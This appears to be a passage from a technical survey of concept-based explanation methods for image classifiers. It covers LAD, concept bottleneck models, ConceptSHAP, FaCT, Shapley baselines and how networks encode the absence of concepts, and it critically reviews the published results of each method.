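To explain a new picture, LAD keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best reconstruct the picture's activations. This step doesn't use CLIP, which helps faithfulness because the amounts now depend on the classifier's own activations. But the amount of "pointy ears" is then linked to actual pointy ears only by the direction that LAD learned for the phrase.

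On 500 ImageNet classes, LAD scored 0.902 on the deletion test, slightly below FACE's 0.939. LAD scored slightly higher than FACE (0.973 against 0.952) on the reverse test, which restores the most important concepts first and measures how quickly accuracy recovers. When Akash and colleagues let the factorisation learn both tables, the deletion score fell to 0.507, so fixing the maps improves the score. On eye photographs LAD scored 0.954, the best of the methods compared. On skin photographs it scored only 0.418, though the other methods did worse. Its concepts there mostly marked the edge of the lesion and the skin around it, rather than the interior that a dermatologist would examine.

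LAD largely failed on a vision transformer. The deletion score was 0.02, partly because the prediction passes through a separate token that the test leaves intact. The maps were also poor. For example, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head.

Deletion scores rise from 0.860 with 10 phrases to 0.956 with 100, but few people would want an explanation with 100 concepts. In a study of 125 people in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), participants recognised about 72% of the concepts in a picture when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts.

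### One network, two probe sets

In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the probe set. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with pictures from the ADE20k collection and once with pictures from the Pascal collection. Both collections come with concept labels. The network stayed the same, so any difference between the explanations had to come from the pictures and their labels.

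One of the methods predicts the network's answer from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the method used the ADE20k collection, and plaything and road when it used Pascal. Some of this difference may arise because the method can only return concepts that the collection labels. But another method, which names single neurons, also gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

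For TCAV, the researchers compared the directions for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in ADE20k and Pascal combined. The average cosine between the ADE20k and Pascal directions for the same concept was below 0.09, so they were nearly at right angles. Yet each set of directions worked on pictures from its own collection. Given one picture with the concept and one without, the directions ranked the picture with the concept higher 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

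The distinction between encoding and decoding may explain part of this disagreement. A linear classifier's weights cancel whatever else varies in its examples, and different things vary in different collections, so the weights of two classifiers for the same concept can point in very different directions. If this were the full explanation, the differences of averages should agree much better than the weights do, which would be easy to check. I doubt they would agree completely, because in the two-activation example, if the striped pictures are brighter by δ, the difference of averages becomes (1 + δ, δ), and δ depends on who took the photographs.

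Concept Activation Regions have the same weakness, since they also learn from examples with and without the concept. ACE and FACE need no concept labels and usually work on pictures of the class in question. This is closer to what Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, which is to use probe images that resemble the network's training images. But the results still depend on the probe images. If every fox in the probe set stands in snow, the pictures give a factorisation no basis for separating the coat from the snow, and FACE's penalty applies only to predictions on those same pictures.

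LAD has more inputs that could change the answer: the pictures, the phrases the language model proposes, and CLIP's estimate of where each phrase applies. Akash and colleagues varied the network, the number of phrases and the fineness of the grid. They did not test LAD with the wrong phrases, such as those for a cat when explaining "electric guitar". If the deletion score stayed high with those phrases, the high score would come from the fixed maps, and the names would mean very little.

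## How a class score is divided among concepts

Finding a concept in a network's activations doesn't show how much it added to a class score or took away from it. This is easiest to work out when the head receives the concept scores themselves and computes a weighted sum of them. The score for class k is then

s_k = b_k + Σ_j w_kj c_j,

where c_j is the score of concept j in the image, w_kj is the weight of that concept for class k, and b_k is the bias, a constant that is the same for every image. The contribution of concept j is the product w_kj c_j.

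Suppose the class "Irish setter" has a bias of 0.5, a weight of +2 for a red coat and a weight of −3 for a spaniel snout. An image with the coat and no snout has concept scores of 1 and 0, so its class score is 0.5 + 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2.5. The coat contributes 2, the snout contributes 0, and the remaining 0.5 is the bias, which belongs to no concept. If the image also showed a spaniel snout, the score would fall to −0.5. The missing snout contributes 0 only because the model represents absence as 0. If contributions were measured relative to an average image, its contribution would be positive.

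To explain why a classifier chose one class over another, one has to subtract one class's weights from the other's before multiplying by the concept scores. Contributions to a single class score aren't enough, because a concept can raise both scores equally. If the red coat also has a weight of +2 for "vizsla", another reddish breed, it raises both scores by 2 and doesn't affect which is higher.

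### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model with a linear head divides a class score exactly among the concepts, by design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models from ordinary networks by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and training each unit to predict its concept. The head receives only these predictions.

One model identifies 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Its head is a single linear layer, so the score for each species is a bias plus the contributions of the attributes. Another model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical measures, such as joint space narrowing. Its head is a small three-layer network. Its predictions also depend only on the concepts, but the effect of a bone spur can vary with the other measures, so no fixed set of weights divides the prediction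 among them.

Training requires examples with labels for both the concepts and the class. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from the concept labels, and the head learns separately to predict the class from the true concept labels. Sequential training uses the same concept predictor but trains the head on its predictions, so the head can adjust to the predictor's mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

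class error + λ × (sum of the concept errors),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units need not correspond to concepts. As λ grows, the result approaches sequential training.

On the bird photographs, the joint model had a species error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, all three bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. In joint training, the class labels influence the concept scores, which helps accuracy but can cause leakage, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise, because the class labels can't influence the concept predictor and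 the head is still trained on imperfect predictions.

The heads of the sequential and joint bird models receive raw concept scores, which can be negative, instead of the 0s and 1s in the setter example. If a missing snout has a raw score of −2, a weight of −3 gives it a contribution of +6, three times that of a red coat with a score of 1. The division is exact with either kind of input, but the amount credited to a missing concept depends on how the model represents absence.

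Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, get an exact sum without labelling the concepts in each image. They start from CLIP, whose lists of numbers for images and phrases are comparable, and write an image's list as

z = Σ_j u_j t_j + ε,

where t_j is CLIP's list for phrase j, u_j is the amount of that concept in the image, and ε is whatever the phrases don't cover. They discard ε and train a new linear head on the rest. The contribution of concept j to class k is then u_j (w_k · t_j), where w_k holds the head's weights for that class. Over eleven image collections, this model averaged 86.97% accuracy, against 87.38% for a linear head trained on the complete lists.

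The new model loses very little accuracy, but the sum describes that model rather than the original classifier. If the explainer has to keep the original classifier, the class score includes an extra term, w_k · ε, from the discarded part, and no concept accounts for it. LAD, the method of Akash and colleagues, has the same problem. It leaves the classifier unchanged and labels each named concept in a picture with its contribution. Because the concepts only approximate the activations, their contributions needn't add up to the whole class score.

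### Learning the concepts along with the classes

In the models of Koh and colleagues, people choose and label the concepts. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced BotCL (Bottleneck Concept Learner), which learns its own concepts while it learns to classify, and represents an image solely by which of them are present. The user sets only the number of concepts, which was 50 for photographs.

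Each concept has a prototype, a list of numbers that training adjusts. For every region m of the image, the model computes an attention value a_m between 0 and 1, which is high where the region matches the prototype. The concept score is

t = tanh(Σ_m a_m),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A linear head without a bias turns these scores into class scores, so every part of a class score belongs to some concept.

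Minimising classification error alone wouldn't make the concepts recognisable, so training also pushes the concept scores towards 0 or 1, makes the regions that match one concept resemble each other, and makes different concepts look different. For photographs, it also compares pairs of images. It recodes presence as +1 and absence as −1, multiplies the two images' values for each concept, and adds up the products. A concept that both images have, or both lack, adds 1 to the total, and one that only one image has subtracts 1. Training raises the total for images of the same class and lowers it for images of different classes.

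This procedure favours stable concepts, those present in nearly all or nearly none of a class's members. Finding them in BotCL is therefore not evidence that ordinary training also favours them.

BotCL was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network with a linear head on bird photographs (74.0% against 73.1%) and on the first 200 classes of ImageNet (79.5% against 78.6%). Its relative accuracy fell with more than 200 classes, and the number of concepts needs tuning for each dataset. People shown the regions that matched a bird concept found a describable pattern in 87% of responses, compared with 95% for regions marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles.

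For handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparison with a decoder that redraws the digit from its concept scores. When they set one concept's score to zero for a 7, the decoder added a circle at the top and the drawing looked more like a 9. They interpret this concept as the absence of the circle. If so, a concept the model marks as present can stand for something absent from the image.

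The concept scores also contain some information beyond whether a concept is present or absent. A concept that fully matches one region scores tanh(1), or about 0.76, while one that fully matches two scores about 0.96. When Wang and colleagues pushed the scores closer to 0 or 1, accuracy fell. They attribute this to the loss of information such as the area a concept covers. A contribution labelled "yellow head" may therefore partly reflect how large the head is in the photograph.

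### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Most networks have no layer of concept scores. For these, Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed a different division in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which divides completeness among the concepts. The completeness of a set of concepts C, written η(C), is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that is kept when the model has only the concept scores to work from. In the paper's experiments, a small network with 500 hidden units rebuilds the activations from these scores.

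ConceptSHAP shares completeness among the concepts by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings according to what each member adds. With m concepts, the share of concept i is

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ].

S runs over every set of concepts that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the concepts in S come before i when all the concepts are put in random order. The second is the completeness that i adds to S. So s_i is the average completeness that concept i adds when the concepts are introduced one at a time in random order.

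Suppose the coat alone gives a completeness of 0.5, the snout alone gives 0.3, and the two together give 0.9. The coat adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.55. The snout adds 0.3 or 0.4, so its share is 0.35, and the two shares add up to 0.9. The rule also gives credit to concepts that are useless alone. In the earlier example of a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of features are on, completeness rises from 0 to 1 only when the last feature is added. Each of the m features is equally likely to be last, so each gets a share of 1/m.

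The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. For a classifier of 50 kinds of animals, Yeh and colleagues found 53 distinct concepts, which can be combined into about 9 quadrillion sets.

The clearest example is a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97. Concept 1, direct criticism with words such as "worst" and "awful", had a share of 0.280. Concept 2, milder negative phrasing with words such as "not" and "too", had a share of 0.306. The two mostly positive concepts had shares of 0.174 and 0.141. The four shares should add up to 0.97 but come to only 0.90, so the published values are presumably approximate.

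Yeh and colleagues then added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review. Direct criticism lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, where higher means more positive. Milder negative phrasing lowered it only to 0.364, even though that concept had the larger share. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps the model recognise weakly negative reviews, which the direct criticism concept would miss.

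That explanation is plausible, and it shows how ConceptSHAP differs from a division of the class score. A concept can change a score a lot but add little accuracy, because other concepts would have given the right answer anyway. ConceptSHAP also doesn't show whether a concept raised or lowered the score. A class-specific version measures accuracy only on images of one class. By this measure, grass was important for "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bobcat", but the measure doesn't show how much the grass added to the score of a particular rabbit image.

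Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to completeness itself. They argue that readers of an explanation must connect the concepts to the prediction in their heads, and nobody can do what a network with 500 hidden units does. Completeness also ignores the importance given to each concept, so reversing the order of the ConceptSHAP shares wouldn't change it. It also doesn't fall as it should when random concepts replace the discovered ones. They propose a linear measure that uses the importance values and checks the scores of all classes.

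### Tracing contributions through a network

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the network so that its class scores are sums of concept contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer. An ordinary layer gets in the way of this because it adds biases, which belong to no input. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have none. If a unit has weights w, scaled to length 1, and receives the input x, its output is

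(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where B is a setting greater than 1 and the cosine is close to 1 when x points in the same direction as w. For any one input, the cosine factor is just a number. The whole layer therefore amounts to multiplying x by a table of weights W(x), which changes from input to input. Several layers in a row amount to multiplying by several such tables, which combine into one.

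The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. FaCT's list has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, shared by all the classes, and each region of the image usually keeps only its 16 or 32 strongest. The rest of the network works from activations rebuilt from these concepts. If u_k is the activation of concept k in one region, and W_k is the weight that the later layers give it for the chosen class, then

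class score = Σ_k contribution_k, with contribution_k = Σ_regions W_k u_k.

The autoencoder has no biases either, so the same method divides each concept's activation among the pixels, producing a heat map whose values add up to the activation. In one photograph, a yellow-colour concept accounts for 4.3% of the "school bus" score. Contributions between layers work the same way. For example, an early concept for curves accounts for 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels.

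Sharing concepts between classes helps explain mistakes. When FaCT classified a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts for the ball, the jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and the players' limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores. Other concepts contributed to only one score.

Adding the concept layer to a B-cos network reduced its ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. This held for three architectures, including a vision transformer.

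Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also introduce the C²-score, which measures whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, they use the concept's heat map to take a weighted average of the features from DINOv2, a separate vision network trained without labels. They then compute the cosine similarity between these averages for every pair of images, giving more weight to images where the concept is strongly active. They subtract the result for random heat maps because images of one class look alike anyway. Random heat maps scored about 0.40 within a single class and almost 0 across all of ImageNet, so without this correction, methods that find concepts separately for each class would have an unfair advantage.

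In one layer, the C²-score was 0.11 for the network's own channels and 0.39 for FaCT's concepts. The score seems to reflect what people find interpretable, since its ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 participants in a user study. But it measures only whether a concept's images are similar according to DINOv2, and doesn't test the concept's name or its effect on the prediction.

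The study's participants looked at the ten images that activated each concept most, then rated the concept's interpretability from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts far above the channels of a B-cos network. Adding heat maps raised ratings, especially in early layers, where the average gain was about half a point. Some of that gain may not come from the heat maps, because the paper plots it for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without them, and concepts chosen for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them.

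Some of FaCT's concepts are hard to interpret. In early layers, a few were active in every image and contributed to every decision, and removing them caused accuracy to collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues think these concepts represent the average activations. If so, they act much like the biases that the architecture was designed to avoid.

### What an exact sum leaves open

In the setter's linear head, removing the red coat lowers the class score by exactly its contribution. This isn't always true in FaCT, because the weights depend on the input. Suppose a B-cos unit has weights (1, 0), input (3, 4) and B = 2. The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 1.8. The second number contributes 0 to this output, but changing it from 4 to 0 makes the cosine 1 and raises the output to 3. An input can therefore affect the output even when its contribution is 0. FaCT's contributions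 are still a useful guide in practice, since removing concepts in order of contribution lowered class scores faster than the other orders Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried.

The same score can also be divided exactly in more than one way. In the earlier factorisation example, the activations (2, 1, 3) can be written as two units of (1, 0, 1) plus one of (0, 1, 1), or as one unit of (1, 0, 1) plus one of (1, 1, 2). With class weights of (1, −1, 1), the score is 4. The first pair of concepts divides it into 4 and 0, and the second divides it into 2 and 2, so the total gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

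Correlated concepts cause a similar problem even when the list of concepts is fixed. Suppose every red-coated dog in the training images also has a feathered tail, and no other dog does. A weight of 2 for the coat and 0 for the tail gives the same scores on these images as a weight of 1 for each, or a weight of 5 for the coat and −3 for the tail. The last pair makes the tail count against "Irish setter", although every setter in the training images has one. The three pairs of weights give different scores only for a dog with just one of the two features.

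The names given to concepts can also be wrong. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an existing method to name the concepts in the basketball picture and chose the best of its top three suggestions for each. The jerseys were named "jerseys", but the person in a sports shirt was named "rugby" and the limbs "flexible". Two other concepts were named "volleyball" and "basketball", which repeat the classes they were supposed to explain.

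In *CFM*, a later model from the same group, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) try to improve the names. They observe that a detailed concept such as "turtle shell" often appears together with a general one such as "turtle". The detailed concept's direction may carry only what the general one leaves out, so they add the two directions before looking for the nearest phrase. A linear head on these concepts reached 78.9% on ImageNet, against 80.2% for one on the original activations. The names were closer to people's descriptions than randomly chosen names were, but this is a weak test, and the researchers acknowledge that naming still needs work.

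Some bottleneck models start with concept names and use CLIP to score how well each one fits the image. Liu, Lin and Tang (2026), in *Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification*, show how unreliable these scores can be. They tested two bird photographs with the phrases "black head", "white head", "red wings" and "gray wings". The correct phrases scored at most 0.3, and the wrong ones scored nearly the same. They report that, across such models, phrases for things absent from an image often score higher than phrases for things present. One common remedy multiplies the scores by 100 and converts them into shares that add up to 1, but this turns a difference of 0.03 into a ratio of about 20 to 1. A linear head divides the class score exactly among these concepts even when the concept scores are wrong.

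*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that training on inaccurate concept labels can produce the same model as training on true ones, provided the errors are uncorrelated with the network's activations. For example, if CLIP mislabels stripes at random, the errors tend to cancel out over many images. But if it labels animals as striped whenever they stand in tall grass, the errors are correlated with activations that represent grass, and the "stripes" score will partly measure grass.

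## How an absent concept counts as evidence

In the Irish setter example, a dog with a red coat and no spaniel snout has a class score of 2.5, and the missing snout contributes nothing because the model records absence as 0. Comparing the dog with an average image gives a different answer. Suppose that half of all the images show the coat and 40% show the snout. The average class score is then

0.5 + 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.3.

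This dog scores 2.2 more than that. The coat adds 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0, and the missing snout adds −3 × (0 − 0.4) = 1.2, so the absence now counts for more than anything in the picture. In general, the contribution of concept j to class k is

w_kj (c_j − r_j),

where r_j is the concept's value in whatever the image is compared with. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the same formula for the Shapley values of a linear model.

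Zero is a poor choice for r_j because its meaning depends on how the data are coded. In an example from that paper, being male contributes either 0 or −10 to the same prediction, depending on whether the code for male is 0 or 1. If the setter model records "no snout" instead of "snout", with a weight of +3 and a bias of −2.5, every image keeps its score, but the missing snout now contributes 3 instead of 0. Measured against the average image, the missing snout contributes 1.2 under either coding.

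The average doesn't describe a real dog, since no dog has 40% of a snout, and using it for comparison gives an absence less credit as the concept becomes rarer. If only 1% of the images showed a spaniel snout, its absence would add just 0.03. Most concepts are rare in a collection with a thousand classes, so this comparison gives almost no credit to most absences, including the one that separates setters from spaniels. Comparing the dog with a spaniel that has the snout but not the coat gives the coat 2 and the missing snout 3, while comparing it with another typical setter gives both 0.

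Even switching from the mean to the median changes the explanation. Most of the images lack the snout, so its median is 0 and its absence no longer gets credit. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns about this choice between zero, mean and median. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different comparison sets define different quantities, so a better calculation can't settle which one is right. That depends on the question. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a borrower will default, *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing the case with the point where the decision would tip. The contributions then add up to how far the case is from the threshold.

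Some concept bottleneck models already measure each concept score against its average. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) and *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) both rescale every concept score to have a mean of 0 over the training images. When the 2023 model identifies a red-headed woodpecker, the red head contributes most, but the lack of "a rosy breast" also raises the class score, and the explanation lists it as "NOT a rosy breast". Strictly, this means the concept score was below average, which is weaker than absence. The 2023 paper's diagrams of whole classes also use "NOT", but there it marks a negative weight.

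### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, avoid the choice of a reference image by comparing an image with the same image after adding the concept. Let x be the rest of the image, let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and let f_j be the activation of neuron j. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept in that image if

f_j(x, C = 1) < f_j(x, C = 0).

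The neuron can also be an output. Adding a spaniel snout to the setter lowers its class score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the score encodes the absence of the snout, however common snouts are in the collection. The definition sets no minimum for the drop, so a neuron qualifies even if the concept lowers its activation only slightly.

A neuron can respond to a concept's absence if it has a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and positive input from somewhere else. Without the positive input, there would often be nothing for the negative weight to lower, because many image networks turn negative activations into 0. For example, a neuron could subtract the output of a spaniel-snout detector from that of a red-coat detector, and output 0 if the result is negative. If each detector outputs 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 for a coat without a snout and 0 for a coat with one. It also outputs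 0 when both are missing, so it detects "red coat and no spaniel snout", not just the missing snout. Adding a bias of 1 would make it respond to the absence even without a coat. An average over the previous layer can also supply the positive input.

Training can produce this arrangement. Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to sort images of scattered red, blue and purple pixels by whether they also contained one green pixel. Training gave the "no green" output a positive weight from the unit that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from the unit that responds to green. Training didn't always succeed, and the researchers report the best of five runs, which is enough to show that a network can learn to encode an absence.

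### Why ordinary explanations miss it

Attribution methods, which produce heat maps, divide an output among the pixels of one image. A missing spaniel snout has no pixels, so it can't receive a share. It would get a negative share of the "Irish setter" score if it were in the picture, but pictures of setters rarely contain one. In the green-pixel experiment, a standard method explained the "no green" output by highlighting the red and blue pixels, which supply the positive input but don't distinguish the classes because they are just as common in the other one.

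Feature visualisation has the opposite difficulty. It searches for images or patches that maximise a neuron's activation, so it leaves out anything that lowers that activation.

Both methods need only a small change. The first change is to compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other classes, which Hesse and colleagues call non-target attribution. On a photograph of a spaniel, the snout should then have a negative share. The second is to search for the images or patches that minimize the activation, measured before the network turns negative values into 0. In the green-pixel experiment, both changes revealed the green pixel.

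Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that neither calculation is new. Some attacks on classifiers already compute how an image's pixels affect the score of a different class, and other researchers had visualised inputs that minimise a neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues' contribution is to interpret the results as evidence about absent concepts.

Non-target attribution takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, since each class needs attributions on images of all the others. A faster version first finds the patches that activate a neuron least, then computes attributions only for the images they came from. On ImageNet, these images had an average negative attribution of 178, against 112 for random images. The high figure for random images suggests a lot of noise, and negative attribution doesn't prove that the network encodes a concept's absence.

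### Pasting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG19 and ResNet-50, which are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For each neuron or channel in the last layer before the head, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner of each. (A channel is a unit that applies the same test at every position in the image.) Some patches were random, while others came from the image regions that activated the channel most or least. The average activations were:

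| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches lowered the activation by about 10% in the two convolutional networks. The least activating patches lowered it by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, so most of the drop came from what the patches showed.

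I find the transformer result much weaker. The least activating patches lowered its activation by 0.10, but random ones lowered it by 0.04 and even the most activating ones by 0.03. The token (list of activations) that the transformer uses for classification hardly responded to the patches, so Hesse and colleagues had to use a different measure, the lowest activation among the tokens. This measures the patch's effect where it did the most damage, but doesn't show whether that damage affects the classification.

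The large drops in the convolutional networks are also less surprising because each channel's activation is an average over the whole image, so a patch with a strongly negative value lowers the average even if nothing else changes. The experiment still shows that the networks assign such negative values to recognisable things, and that the effect carries over to new images.

Encoded absence was very common by this test. The least activating patches gave significantly different activations from random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Within ResNet-50, however, the effect was strong only in the first and last blocks of layers and modest in between. In the third block, for example, random patches gave an activation of 0.24 and the least activating ones 0.18.

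The patches suggest that absent concepts help a channel distinguish similar classes. A channel that responds to Border collies had low activations for Leonbergers, a larger breed that also has long hair. Hesse and colleagues found the same pattern in other channels, where the suppressing patches came from classes closely related to the one the channel supports. This makes sense, because a classifier doesn't need to check for Leonberger features to tell a collie from a car. But the evidence is a handful of illustrations. For each channel, the researchers chose three patches by hand from eight candidates, and the full sets were more mixed.

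Hesse and colleagues also tested whether the patches change the network's prediction. For each correctly classified image, they found the most important channel in ResNet-50 and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect was not due to suppression, since a patch showing a Leonberger lowers the score for "Border collie" but is also good evidence for "Leonberger". When they stopped any neuron's activation from rising above its original value, the prediction changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This difference of 4.7 points is the better estimate of the effect of suppression alone, though it comes from targeting only one channel per image.

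### A shortcut based on absence

An encoded absence can also be a bias. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, coloured stickers often appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier may learn to use them. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. They then tried to remove the bias by penalising attribution to the patch.

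The usual penalty applies only to the score for the correct class. Since only benign images contained a patch, the penalty covered only the patch's contribution to the "benign" score, and the patch could still lower the "malignant" score. If the patch adds 3 to "benign" and subtracts 3 from "malignant", removing the first effect still leaves "benign" with an advantage of 3. Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalized attribution to the patch in the "malignant" score.

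They tested the models on images without patches, and on images with the bias inverted, so that only the malignant ones had a patch. The accuracies, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Correction during training | No patches | Inverted bias | Malignant images with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Presence only | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

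Without correction, the model had learned little besides the patch. When no image had one, it classified nearly everything as malignant, which is right half the time. Correcting for presence alone fixed most of this, and correcting for absence as well brought accuracy to 0.81, the same as a model trained without the bias. The gain from adding the absence correction is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.03). The improvement under the inverted bias, from 0.41 to 0.59, is much clearer. It also appeared when only half the training images carried the bias (0.46 to 0.64), but was smaller in a vision transformer (0.56 to 0.60).

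I think Hesse and colleagues go too far in concluding that their correction removes the bias. The corrected model classified 88% of malignant images correctly without a patch and only 43% with one, so a coloured patch could still make it miss a cancer. Yet only about 8% of its attribution fell inside the patch under the inverted bias. Training had reduced the patch's attribution more than its actual influence. Hesse and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty by testing on unbiased data, which a developer with a biased collection may not have.

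### Adding a concept and nothing else

The definition of encoded absence assumes that one can add a concept to an image and leave the rest unchanged. Hesse and colleagues admit that this is an idealisation, since a pasted patch always covers something. They checked how much this matters in the two experiments where they had put the concept into the training images themselves. There they could add it to other images in the same way and compare the result with pasting in a piece of another image. In the green-pixel experiment, the output fell from 0.22 to −0.11 with either method. In the skin-lesion experiment, it fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they added the coloured patch as in training and to −0.98 when they pasted it, so pasting gave the right direction but overstated the drop by more than a third. There is no such check for ImageNet, because nobody can add a Leonberger's snout to a Border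 collie without changing something else in the image.

The same check shows how noisy negative attributions are. The skin images' average negative attribution was already 927 without a coloured patch, and adding one raised it to 1,469.

Hesse and colleagues also tie each concept to a single neuron, although concepts often lie along directions that combine many neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Their definition can be extended to a direction v by replacing the neuron's activation with v · z, where z is the layer's list of activations. Their experiments don't use this version, which would first require finding good directions. Some networks also pass negative activations on to the next layer. A strongly negative activation could then represent the presence of a concept, and the lowest activations would have to be read as evidence of presence instead of absence.

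### Other meanings of absence

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, had already described neurons with logical formulas that can include "not", such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They marked the places in a collection of labelled images where a neuron's activity was in its top 0.5%, then searched for the formula that best matched those places. The score is the area covered by both the neuron and the formula, divided by the area covered by either. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a poor match. Of the 88 neurons in their sample that had a meaningful description, 10 had a description of the form "this AND NOT that".

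A NOT in these formulas means that the neuron is inactive where the concept appears. The concept may suppress the neuron, or there may be nothing there that activates it. A detector of muddy water would fit "water AND NOT blue" even if blue had no effect on it. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing the NOT concepts, the activation was 2.51 in VGG19, compared with 2.53 for random patches in the same channels, and it didn't change in ResNet-50. This shows that being inactive where a concept appears differs from being suppressed by it, but it doesn't make the formulas wrong. "Water AND NOT blue" describes the response to blue water, which pasting a blue patch into a corner doesn't test. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human labels with labels from a model, but still defines NOT by overlap.

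Another idea comes from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. Doctors call such missing symptoms pertinent negatives. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for them in classifiers by finding the smallest addition to an input that changes the predicted class. For a handwritten 3, this can be a short line at the top that would turn it into a 5. They search for an addition δ to the image x that minimises

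c · L(x + δ) + β Σ|δ_i| + Σδ_i² + γ ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖².

The first term, L, is high as long as the classifier still predicts the original class. The next two keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. The last term uses AE, a network trained to redraw ordinary digits, so it is large when the altered image doesn't look like an ordinary digit. The weights c, β and γ set how much each part matters.

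A concept can be an encoded absence without being a pertinent negative, or the reverse. Suppose adding the snout lowers the "Irish setter" score from 2.5 to −0.5, but every other class stays below −0.5. The prediction doesn't change, so the snout is an encoded absence but not a pertinent negative. If adding the snout instead leaves the setter score at 2.5 and raises "Sussex spaniel" from −2 to 3, the prediction changes, so the snout is a pertinent negative even though the setter score doesn't encode its absence. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) treats finding a pertinent negative as the same problem as finding a counterfactual, a changed input that gets a different answer. The contrastive sets of Canizales and colleagues also explain a change of answer, and can combine present and absent concepts.

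In images of white digits on a black background, a black pixel means that nothing is there, so it is easy to decide what counts as an addition. In a colour photograph, a black pixel can be part of an object, such as a dog's nose. Luss, Chen and colleagues therefore add named attributes instead of pixels in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2019). For photographs of faces, they train a classifier for each attribute, such as glasses or a smile, and use an image generator to search for a realistic face that changes the prediction. The search penalises any fall in an attribute's score, so that it adds attributes without removing any. The resulting explanation is easier to understand, but it depends on the attribute classifiers and the generator as well as on the model under study.

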